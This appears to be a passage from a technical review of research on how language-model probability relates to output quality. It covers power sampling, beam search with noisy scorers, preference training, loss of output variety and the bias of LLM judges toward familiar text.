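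The prompts came from six benchmarks, with up to 500 from each: MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), HumanEval (short Python programs), MedQA (medical exams), MMLU (only algebra, anatomy and astronomy) and IFEval (instructions about the form of the response).

Across prompts, more probable answers were usually right more often. For each model, method and benchmark, Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers by log-probability, split them into ten equal groups and compared each group's average log-probability with its accuracy. In their main example, Qwen3-8B before post-training, the correlation was nearly perfect on MATH500 and weaker but positive on four other benchmarks. Averaging within groups makes a correlation look stronger than it is for individual answers, but a rank correlation over individual answers showed the same pattern. Dividing the log-probabilities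 by length hardly changed the rank correlations, so the tendency of shorter answers to have higher log-probabilities doesn't explain them.

On IFEval, the correlation was negative for models without post-training and slightly positive for post-trained models. The researchers suggest that the models without post-training had seen few examples of instruction following, or gave high probability to natural-looking text that ignored the required format. Across all benchmarks, the correlation tended to be stronger where the model was more accurate.

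Among answers to the same prompt, probability was a weak predictor of correctness. Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.25 and calculated the correlation between probability and correctness separately for each prompt. These correlations were spread evenly around zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. The correlations tended to be more positive for prompts that the model answered correctly more often, but they varied widely.

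Stricter settings of a decoding method almost always produced more probable answers, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method consistently beat sampling at a temperature of 0.25, even when the researchers chose each method's best setting after seeing the results. Top-k and similar methods often produced answers that were less probable but more accurate.

An invented example shows how these findings can all be true, though they seem to conflict. Suppose a model answers each of three prompts many times, and we split its answers to each prompt into a less probable and a more probable half.

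| Prompt | Less probable half: log-probability | Less probable half: right | More probable half: log-probability | More probable half: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −10 | 90% | −6 | 90% |
| Medium | −30 | 50% | −20 | 60% |
| Hard | −60 | 30% | −45 | 20% |
| *Average* | −33.3 | 56.7% | −23.7 | 56.7% |

Across the three prompts, probability and accuracy rise together because answers to easier prompts are both more probable and more often correct. Within each prompt, the more probable half of the answers is no more accurate for the easy prompt, more accurate for the medium one and less accurate for the hard one, so average accuracy is the same in both halves. Drawing equally from both halves gives an average log-probability of −28.5. A decoding method that always returned an answer from the more probable half would raise this to −23.7 and leave accuracy unchanged. It can't benefit from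 the correlation across prompts because it only chooses among answers to the prompt it is given.

The experiment used a temperature of 0.25, at which nearly all the answers are already probable, so a correlation near zero doesn't show that very improbable answers are just as good. The comparison between methods also starts from that temperature, so it leaves out the often large gain from switching from plain sampling to low-temperature sampling.

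The main results also exclude long reasoning. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode often used up the 3,072 tokens allowed per response before giving an answer, so Zenn and Geiping turned that mode off. It is an open question whether the same pattern holds for current reasoning models.

### Votes weighted by probability

Self-consistency samples several answers to a question and returns the most common final answer. Like minimum Bayes risk decoding, it allows texts with different wording to count in each other's favor. Zenn and Geiping found that, for low-temperature samples, giving more probable texts more weight in the vote often did worse than counting every vote equally.

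If each vote is weighted by the full probability of its text, one text can decide the result. Suppose three solutions end in "12", with log-probabilities of −20, −22 and −25, and one ends in "15", with −17. With equal votes, "12" wins three to one. With weighted votes, "15" gets about 95% of the weight, because its solution is about 20 times as probable as the most probable solution ending in "12".

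Weighting also counts probability twice. A plain sampler already produces probable texts more often, so multiplying each vote by the text's probability gives every text an expected weight proportional to its probability squared. The weighted vote therefore sharpens the distribution, and it can help only if the more probable answers to the question are better.

Replacing the low-temperature samples with ones from a power sampler mostly improved equal voting on MATH500 but made it worse on GPQA and MMLU. Zenn and Geiping saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned models on the models' own high-probability answers, which often helped on MATH500 and had mixed effects elsewhere. Training a model on its most probable answers reinforces its mistakes when those answers are no better than its others.

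### When sharpening helps

Sharpening a model with the power distribution means raising each whole text's probability to a power α. Zenn and Geiping show that the average of any property of the text then changes with α at a rate equal to the covariance, under that distribution, between the property and the text's log-probability. Raising α slightly therefore improves accuracy exactly when correctness and log-probability are positively correlated.

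For correctness, the property is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its average is the accuracy, *a*. The identity then becomes:

rate of change of *a* = *a*(1 − *a*) × (average log-probability of right answers − average log-probability of wrong answers)

For example, if half the answers are right and their average log-probability is 2 higher than that of the wrong answers, the rate is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Raising α from 1 to 1.1 would add about five percentage points to accuracy. If the wrong answers have the higher average log-probability, sharpening lowers accuracy.

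The identity applies to one prompt at a time, so the change in accuracy on a whole benchmark depends on the average of these within-prompt covariances, not on the correlation across prompts. Sharpening can therefore fail to improve accuracy even when that correlation is nearly perfect.

The identity uses averages over the distribution at the current α, so sharpening can help at first and then do harm. Suppose one short, wrong answer has a probability of 0.2, five good solutions have 0.1 each, and 30 solutions with different slips have 0.01 each.

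| Power α | Short wrong answer | Good solutions | Solutions with slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 32% | 57% | 11% |
| 2 | 43% | 54% | 3% |
| 4 | 76% | 24% | 0% |

Mild sharpening mainly removes the slips, and accuracy rises from 50% to 57%. Once few slips are left, further sharpening moves probability from the good solutions to the short wrong answer, and accuracy falls. Accuracy therefore follows an inverted U, even though it doesn't depend on whether readers find the text boring. If the most probable text were right, accuracy would approach 100% with enough sharpening.

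### Gains from power sampling

Karan and Du proposed power sampling as an alternative to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it generate answers and raising the probability of those that pass a check. Some researchers think this training mostly sharpens what the model could already do. If so, sampling from a sharpened version of the original model should produce similar gains without training.

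The sampler described earlier builds the answer in blocks of 192 tokens and attempts ten rewrites per block. For a typical MATH500 answer, it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

*Scalable Power Sampling* replaces the rewriting with a method that looks ahead. At each block, the method tries eight candidates, generates eight continuations of each, and uses the continuations' probabilities to estimate how good the texts after that candidate will be. It was up to about ten times as fast as the original. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with no post-training, with α = 4 for both power samplers.

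| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Most probable of 32 answers | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.2% |
| Equal vote among 16 answers | 67.0% | 74.2% | 28.2% |
| Power sampling by rewriting | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| Power sampling by looking ahead | 70.8% | 75.6% | 34.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

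On MATH500, power sampling came close to reinforcement learning, but lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation, alone produced 13 of the 21 points gained. On GPQA, the original sampler beat low temperature by 1.5 points, or three of the 198 questions. With the math-focused version of the model, equal voting reached 78.9% on MATH500, ahead of both power samplers and slightly ahead of reinforcement learning.

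The size of the HumanEval gain depends on the test setup. *Power-SMC* reports 64.0% for plain sampling and 78.1% for its own power sampler, with the same model and benchmark. Its plain-sampling score is almost twice the one in the table. The prompts or the code extraction method probably differed, and part of the larger gain in the table may come from fixing badly formatted answers.

Power sampling adds little to a model that reinforcement learning has already sharpened. It raised the MATH500 accuracy of a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B with such training from 49.2% to 50.2%, while sampling at a temperature of 0.25 lowered it to 41.2%.

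Stronger sharpening improved accuracy only up to a point. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, accuracy was highest at powers of 4 and 5 and lower at 8. Karan and Du also found 4 best, although accuracy changed little above 2. They write that directly maximizing probability is "not necessarily optimal for reasoning". This resembles the rise and fall in the invented example, provided the samplers really draw from their target distributions.

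### Do the samplers reach their target?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) show in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that, at least with a realistic amount of computation, power samplers in effect keep the most probable candidate almost every time, when they should choose at random. Total log-probabilities of long texts differ by tens of units, and raising the probabilities to the power of 4 turns a difference of 10 into a factor of e⁴⁰.

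Their clearest example is the method in *Power-SMC*, which extends many partial texts in parallel, gives each a weight, and at intervals copies those with high weights and drops the rest. In a run with 64 partial texts, only about eight had meaningful weight after 64 tokens, and by the end all 64 texts descended from six openings. The probability of the output barely changed with α.

To test whether the power distribution mattered, Talwar and colleagues built a simple search with no random weighting. It generates 16 texts at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps and copies the four most probable. They also trained a model to match the power distribution, using the original model's log-probability as part of the reward. The table shows accuracy on MATH500.

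| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Best-of-N by total log-probability | 62.6% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-N by log-probability per token | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Simple search over partial texts | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| *Power-SMC* | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Model trained to match the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

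The simple search did almost as well as the power sampler, so the gains on MATH500 seem to come from selecting probable partial texts. But on GPQA, the same search scored lower than sampling at temperature 0.25 with all three models. This fits the finding that probability predicts correctness within a prompt on MATH500 but hardly at all on most other benchmarks.

The model trained to match the power distribution gave the best results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including 41.0% on GPQA compared with 35.1% at low temperature. For Phi-3.5-mini, it was worse than the simple search on MATH500. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has no post-training, its answers became much too short. Talwar and colleagues attribute this to the fact that short texts tend to have higher total probability. In their view, the usual samplers avoid this failure because they don't reach the power distribution.

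This is a recent counterpart to the empty translations that exact search found. It also helps explain why, in best-of-N with the same model, choosing by total log-probability gained nothing over a single sample, while choosing by log-probability per token gained four points. The lengths Karan and Du measured also suggest this. Their power samples from a related math model averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for plain samples, although an accurate sampler should generally favor short texts.

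Mild sharpening also helped when the model made a large number of attempts at a problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with a power of 1.5 was more likely than the original model to get at least one answer right. At higher powers this chance fell because the answers became too similar.

### A floor for probability

Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* that probability is useful mainly for rejecting the worst answers. This would follow if very improbable answers are bad and the differences among probable ones mean little. They used Qwen-2.5-3B to generate 100 answers per problem for 500 problems from each of three sets, covering school mathematics, science questions and mixed reasoning tasks. They sampled at a temperature of 1 with a top-p of 0.95, so the answers covered a wider range of probability than those of Zenn and Geiping.

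Shi and colleagues then used a log-probability cutoff to label answers, counting every answer above it as right and every answer below it as wrong. The labels quickly became more accurate as they raised the cutoff to −2.5. Accuracy stayed about level between −2.5 and −1.0, then dropped above −1.0. Values this close to zero are presumably averages per token. The best cutoff was about as accurate as asking a language model with three or seven billion parameters to judge the answers.

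The test's accuracy drops above −1.0 because a strict cutoff labels many right answers as wrong. This differs from the falling side of an inverted U, where the answers themselves would get worse. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right and only five answers pass the cutoff, all of them right. The test then labels those five and the 50 wrong answers correctly, so it is only 55% accurate even though the most probable answers were all right. To find out whether quality falls, we would need the share of right answers at each level of probability.

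The result does support setting a minimum probability, and the paper's decoding method uses one. The method looks for answers above the minimum that differ in meaning. In a test on two of the problem sets, keeping the 25 most probable of 100 answers retained at least one right answer for 92% of problems. Grouping the answers by meaning and keeping the most probable one from each of 25 groups raised this to 95%.

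Averages per token are also biased. Shi and colleagues found that tokens become more predictable later in a text because the model has more context. A long answer can therefore have a better average than a short one without being better reasoned.

### Choosing reasoning steps by a noisy score

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's own probabilities with a trained judge of reasoning in beam search for reasoning. The search proceeds by whole reasoning steps, each about a paragraph long. With a beam width of k, it generates k possible next steps for each of k partial solutions and keeps the best k of the k² results. A width of one means ordinary sampling with no selection.

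They tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. One version of the search scored each partial solution by its perplexity under the model that wrote it. The other used a separate model trained to estimate whether the latest step was correct.

| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Trained scorer, width 1 | Trained scorer, width 4 |
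|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Selecting by perplexity did not improve Qwen's results, and it lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. The same search with the trained scorer raised results by between 3.4 and 8.9 points. Wider search can therefore help these models, and the difference in results comes from the score used to guide it.

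The evidence that accuracy fell is weaker than the evidence that it didn't rise. At width 4, the standard error of accuracy is 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. If the runs at different widths are independent, neither loss is larger than about one and a half standard errors. Perplexity is an average per token, so this search wasn't designed to find the text with the highest total probability.

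#### A limit on useful candidates

Dalal and colleagues explain the results with a theory about noisy scores. In the theory, a search chooses among n candidates, only one of which is right. The right candidate's quality is higher than that of the others by D. Each candidate's score is its quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s.

The right candidate's score is D higher on average than that of any particular wrong one. But the search compares it with the best-scoring of n − 1 wrong candidates, and with more candidates there is a greater chance that one has a large error in its favor. The largest of m such errors is about s√(2 ln m) on average. The best wrong candidate catches up with the right one when

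s√(2 ln(n − 1)) = D.

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives n = 1 + exp(D²/2s²), which Dalal and colleagues call the maximum useful number of candidates. Since a beam of width k compares k² candidates, the maximum useful width is the square root of n, rounded down.

| D/s | Maximum useful candidates | Beam width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2.33 | 16.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 91.0 | 9 |

The limit rises very steeply with the quality of the scorer, so improving the scorer helps much more than widening the beam. The researchers conclude that the maximum beam width is one with perplexity as the scorer and at least four with the trained scorer. But they inferred these widths from the accuracy results that the theory is supposed to explain, without measuring D or s, so the agreement isn't an independent test.

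#### Does the theory predict a decline?

Dalal and colleagues say that search beyond the limit should lower accuracy, but under their own assumptions, picking the top-scoring candidate never does worse than picking at random from the same candidates. The right candidate's score has the same spread of errors as the others and a higher average, so it comes first more often than any other single candidate. The table gives its exact chance of coming first.

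| D/s | Candidates, one of them right | Random pick is right | Top score is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 33% | 63% |
| 1 | 16 | 6% | 26% |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 8% |
| 2.33 | 16 | 6% | 70% |
| 3 | 91 | 1% | 69% |

With D/s at 1, the limit is 2.6 candidates, but even with 100 candidates, the top-scoring one is still right eight times as often as a random pick. Its accuracy falls from 63% to 8% only because the theory assumes that only one candidate is right, however many there are. With a real model, drawing more samples also produces more right ones.

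The theory predicts that accuracy never falls as the pool grows if the share of right candidates stays the same. Suppose half the candidates are right and D/s is 1. A candidate whose score is halfway between the average scores of right and wrong candidates is equally likely to be right or wrong. If a candidate scores 2s above that midpoint, the odds are 7.4 to 1 that it is right. A larger pool tends to have a higher top score, so its winner is more likely to be right.

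The improvement almost disappears when the scorer is very noisy. If D/s is 0.1, a candidate that scores 2.5s above the average wrong one is right only 56% of the time, barely better than a random pick. Equal, independent noise can therefore explain why Qwen gained nothing from perplexity, but not why Llama and Mistral would get worse.

Accuracy can fall only if wrong candidates are especially common among the highest scores. This can happen even when right candidates score higher on average, if the scores of wrong ones vary more. Suppose right and wrong candidates are equally common, with average scores of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, respectively. A candidate with a score of 2 is twice as likely to be right as wrong, but one with a score of 5 is about 65 times as likely to be wrong as right. The highest-scoring candidate would usually be right in a small pool but wrong in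 a very large one. When perplexity is the score, a predictable but useless step, such as repeating the question, could be one of these high-scoring errors.

Dalal and colleagues looked for such errors in the Mistral model's answers to biology questions. In 25 cases where a single sample was right and the search with width 4 was wrong, the wrong solution consistently had lower perplexity. But the search selects for low perplexity, so its solutions should usually have lower perplexity whether they are right or wrong. A fair comparison would also need cases where the search was right and the single sample was wrong.

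They also found that in 44% of 2,770 selections the two best scores differed by less than 0.1. In one selection, a path to a wrong answer scored 0.009 better than a path to the right one. Differences this small suggest that many selections were close to random, which would make the search useless but not harmful. A direct test would be to sort the candidate steps by perplexity and check whether the share that leads to right answers drops among the most predictable ones.

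## Models and judges shaped by human preferences

Most of the ratings behind the inverted U come from studies that used models trained only to predict text. Chat models also go through preference training, which makes a model more likely to give answers that people, or a reward model trained on their choices, score highly. The same text can be probable under the original model and improbable under the preference-trained one, or the reverse, so calling a text probable is ambiguous without naming the model.

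### What the training does to each text

A common form of preference training maximizes the average reward of the model's answers minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The penalty is a constant b times the average of log(q/p) over the trained model's answers, where p is an answer's original probability and q its new one. Without the penalty, the model could put all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. With it, the best possible trained model gives each text the probability

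q = p × exp(reward/b) / Z,

where Z rescales the results so that they add up to one. If b is 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability by e², or about 7.4, relative to the other answers.

Taking logarithms gives log q = log p + reward/b − log Z. Of two answers that were equally probable before, the one with the higher reward is now more probable, so the trained model's probabilities should follow quality more closely than the original model's did. But the most probable text can still be bad. Suppose the original model gives an empty answer a log-probability of −9 and the best full answer −40. The full answer overtakes the empty one only if its reward is more than 31 × b higher. With b at 0.1 that is 3.1 points, which a reward model might well award, but with b at 1 it is 31 points. Nobody appears to have checked this with exact search on a preference-trained model.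 (Alpaca and Guanaco, which still had some empty modes, had learned from example answers.)

In Sui's fiction experiment, the link between surprise and higher scores for model-written sentences tended to be stronger with the probabilities of instruction-tuned models than with those of their base versions. This suggests that the falling side of the curve, where more probable text is worse, remains after instruction tuning, at least for fiction scored by a machine.

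### A sum that stays nearly fixed

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, studied the other probability, that of the model before training. Their argument starts from the formula above. Draw N answers from the trained model by plain sampling and average both sides:

average log q = average log p + (average reward)/b − log Z.

The left side is the average log-probability of the model's own samples, which for a large set is close to the negative of the model's entropy, H. Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of a miss larger than ε to V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of the answers' information content. With V at 400, N at 10,000 and ε at 1, that chance is at most 4%. Rearranging gives

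average log p + (average reward)/b ≈ log Z − H.

The right-hand side is fixed once training ends, so if one large set of answers has an average reward one point higher than another set, its average log-probability under the original model must be about 1/b lower.

A small invented example with b = 1 shows the effect. The original model can write a standard answer, a lively answer or any of 200 garbled ones.

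| Answer | Original log-probability | Reward | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −1 | 1 | 36.8% | 40% |
| Lively | −2 | 2 | 13.5% | 40% |
| Garbled | −6 each | 0 | 49.6% | 20% |

The standard and lively answers are equally probable under the trained model, so replacing one with the other in a set of 100 samples doesn't change the average log q. It does move the reward and the original log-probability in opposite directions.

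| Standard | Lively | Garbled | Average original log-probability | Average reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 20 | −2.30 | 1.10 | −1.20 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | −2.40 | 1.20 | −1.20 |
| 30 | 50 | 20 | −2.50 | 1.30 | −1.20 |

The relation reverses across single answers from the trained model. Original probability and reward correlate positively (+0.63), because the garbled answers have the lowest values of both. Statisticians call such a reversal between individuals and groups Simpson's paradox.

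The fixed sum doesn't produce the reversal by itself, however. Random sets also differ in how many garbled answers they contain. A set with 45 standard, 45 lively and 10 garbled answers averages −1.95 and 1.35, both higher than for any set in the table. For independent draws, the correlation between two averages equals the correlation between the single values, whatever the size of the sets, so the averages of random sets in this example would also correlate at +0.63. Larger sets keep the sum closer to its fixed value, but they also keep each of its two parts closer to a fixed value. The falling line appears only if something spreads the sets out along it, such as a deliberate selection of sets or a change of decoding method.

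### The experiments behind the trade-off

Tan and colleagues used both methods to spread the sets out. In a toy experiment with 1,000 artificial texts, they built sets that evenly covered ten bands of original log-probability. Among the sets whose average log q was close to the expected value, the correlation between average log-probability and average reward was −0.92. For single texts, the rank correlation was +0.43.

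The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on preferences for helpful answers, along with its original version and its reward model. The researchers generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and repeated this for 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. Single answers again showed a positive rank correlation (+0.38), and sets of answers a strong negative one (−0.93). Higher temperatures gave answers that were less probable under the original model but had a higher average reward. At a temperature of 1, top-k, nucleus and the other truncation methods all earned less reward than plain sampling, which GPT-2's raters had placed last. (One comparison seems to contradict the trade-off: nucleus sampling with a share of 0.95 earned less reward than with 0.90, although it deletes fewer tokens.)

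The correlation of −0.93 comes from 50,000 sets, but these are far from independent. Tan and colleagues drew 2,000 sets from each of the 25 collections of answers, with 200,000 draws per set, so all the sets from one collection have nearly the same averages. In effect, the correlation describes 25 decoding settings. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because it covers plain samples, and changing the temperature also changes the average log q. Reward rose with temperature for this model and this reward, but it may not for others. The positive correlation for single answers pools answers to 1,000 prompts, so it may partly reflect how easy each prompt was.

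Tan and colleagues repeated the test on a Mistral model trained by direct preference optimization, a method that needs no separate reward model. They calculated a reward from the ratio of the trained model's probability to the original model's and found a correlation of −0.97. Since the original model's probability is the denominator of that ratio, some negative correlation is built in.

This falling line is a different finding from the falling side of the rating curve. The rating curve compares single texts, using the probabilities of the model that wrote them, and falls only beyond a turning point. The line compares averages over whole sets of texts, using the original model's probabilities, and falls throughout. Its derivation works for any reward, so the line is not evidence that readers dislike probable text. If the reward counted mentions of penguins, for example, typical sets with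 more mentions would also have to be less probable under the original model.

### Raters' taste for typical text

The reward usually comes from people's choices, and those choices may depend on probability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that measured the GPT-2 curve, argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters prefer typical text even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias, and cite psychological research showing that people like familiar things and tend to believe text that is easy to process.

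They tested the idea on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a data set in which people scored answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness scores. They measured each answer's log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and used the difference between the two answers to predict which had the higher helpfulness score.

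The more probable answer tended to win. Each standard deviation of difference in probability multiplied its odds of winning by 1.42 with one base model and 1.47 with the other, so an answer one standard deviation more probable than the other would win about 59% of the time. The effect remained when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness statistically. In four other preference data sets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. Those comparisons don't control for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the judgments in one of the data sets.

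Among equally correct answers, the more probable ones may be clearer or better organized, in which case raters are right to find them more helpful. Length could also contribute, because tokens tend to become more predictable later in a text and raters may like longer answers. The regression doesn't control for clarity, organization or length. It also fits a single slope, so it can't detect a turning point. If most of these answers lie on the rising side of the curve, an inverted U would produce this result.

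Expert readers can prefer less probable text. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) compares the perplexity of 8,005 conference papers with their reviewers' ratings. Ratings rose with perplexity, although the correlation was as low as 0.03 for one language model. Papers with high perplexity were more likely to be rated in the top 5%, and award-winning papers had higher perplexity than the rest. Reviewers look for new ideas, which most chatbot users don't need.

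### From raters' taste to narrower output

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also calculate what typicality bias would do to a trained model. Suppose the reward is an answer's true quality plus w times its original log-probability. The formula for the trained model then becomes

q ∝ p^(1 + w/b) × exp(true quality/b).

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so among them the trained model follows a power distribution with exponent 1 + w/b. If w equals b, training squares the original probabilities before rescaling them.

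The bias they measured implies much less sharpening than this formula might suggest, because their estimate of w, 0.57 with Llama 3.1, applies to the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total. For an answer of L tokens, the exponent is therefore 1 + 0.57/(bL). If b is 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, the exponent is about 1.3 for a 20-token joke and 1.03 for a 200-token answer. A bias of this size could help explain why a chat model keeps telling the same joke, but it would hardly narrow the range of long answers.

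But chat models' output is clearly narrower. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, the exponential of the entropy per token. A value of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally probable tokens at each step. Training models to follow instructions and match human preferences lowered the branching factor by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

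Much of the narrowing happens during supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes before preference training and teaches a model to imitate example answers. In one open series of models, fine-tuning cut the branching factor for stories from 4.05 to 2.35, and two different preference methods each lowered it only to 2.17. In the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, however, preference training caused the larger drop (25.6%, compared with 14.9% for fine-tuning).

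Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They generated 16 answers per prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The table shows each change as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
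|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (imitates reasoning texts from two models) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (imitates a broader mix) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers with each other, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming tasks and 83% on instructions about the form of a response. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that fine-tuning can also leave a model with more variety than the texts it imitates, depending on the model and the data. Typicality bias is therefore at most one of several causes of the lost variety.

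### What temperature can still change

Decoding settings should matter less when a model has fewer plausible tokens to choose from. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics exam questions, comparing cautious sampling (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9) with plain sampling.

| Model | Cautious sampling | Plain sampling | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
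| Llama-3-70B, instruction-tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |

Training made both models less sensitive, but the smaller one still lost a fifth of its accuracy under plain sampling. The tail of improbable tokens therefore remains a problem for some trained models.

Raising the temperature is also a poor way to restore variety. The blog post *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2* reports that Qwen3, when told to pick a random weekday, chose Wednesday about 80% of the time. If the other four weekdays share the remaining 20% equally, a temperature of 2 would lower Wednesday's share only to 50%, instead of the 20% expected from a uniform choice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this kind of failure to the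 next-token probabilities themselves.

Changing the request can make a model's output more varied. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked directly for a joke about cars five times and got the same joke each time. They then asked for five jokes at once, each with its probability, and got five different ones. Across poems, stories and jokes, this method increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. So a trained model can still produce much of the variety that a direct request doesn't bring out.

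### Model judges and familiar text

Language models now do much of the judging that people used to do. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the choices of eight such models with those of people on Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two chatbots' answers. Of the eight, GPT-4 favoured its own answers most. It chose its own answer 94.5% of the time when people preferred that answer, but chose the other answer only 42.5% of the time when people preferred the other.

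The researchers suspected that judges favour text that is predictable to them, which would include their own. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity under the judge and compared the judge's choices with people's in each group. Four of the six open models tested favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, and for these four it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured low perplexity more strongly than people did.

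People judged the same pairs, so a real link between low perplexity and quality can't easily explain the gap. But Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, so it is missing from this part of the study.

Familiarity probably explains part of judges' preference for their own answers, but later work suggests that some judges also respond to something else in them. Part of the preference may be deserved, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a finding that simple comparisons can mix bias with real differences in the quality of the answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that judges favoured their own answers even within the quarter of answers that were most predictable to each judge. In that quarter, the bias ratio, which is 1 for an impartial judge, was 1.48 on programming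 tasks but only 1.03 on health questions.

### How a judge can hide the falling side

A judge that favors familiar text can change the shape of the measured curve. For example, true quality might peak at a log-probability of −2 per token, while the judge adds a bonus for every unit of log-probability above −4.

| Log-probability per token | True quality | Score with a bonus of 2 per unit | Score with a bonus of 4 per unit |
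|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| −3 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| −2 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| −1 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| Near 0 | 6 | 14 | 22 |

The smaller bonus moves the turning point from −2 to −1. With the larger bonus, scores for the same texts rise all the way to a probability of 1.

The people who rated GPT-2's texts presumably liked familiar text too, yet their ratings still fell at high probability. Their preference for familiar text can't have caused that decline, and may have made it look smaller than it was. Ratings from model judges are less reassuring. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) lists several continuations with their perplexity under OLMo2-13B, and the two with the lowest perplexity are a text full of repetitions and one with very simple words and sentences. A judge that rewarded low perplexity strongly enough would rank these two first. Model judges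 also preferred the stories and summaries produced with Ahmed and Singh's decoding method, but that method makes text more predictable, so the same doubt applies.

Developers also use such judgments to train models, which makes a preference for familiar text part of the reward. In the Olmo 3 experiment, GPT-4.1-mini preferred the stories of the Think and Instruct versions to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But the 16 stories written for each prompt became less varied, falling from the equivalent of 6.9 different stories to about 2.6. The judge compared two stories at a time, so its choices could not reflect how much each winner resembled the same model's other stories.
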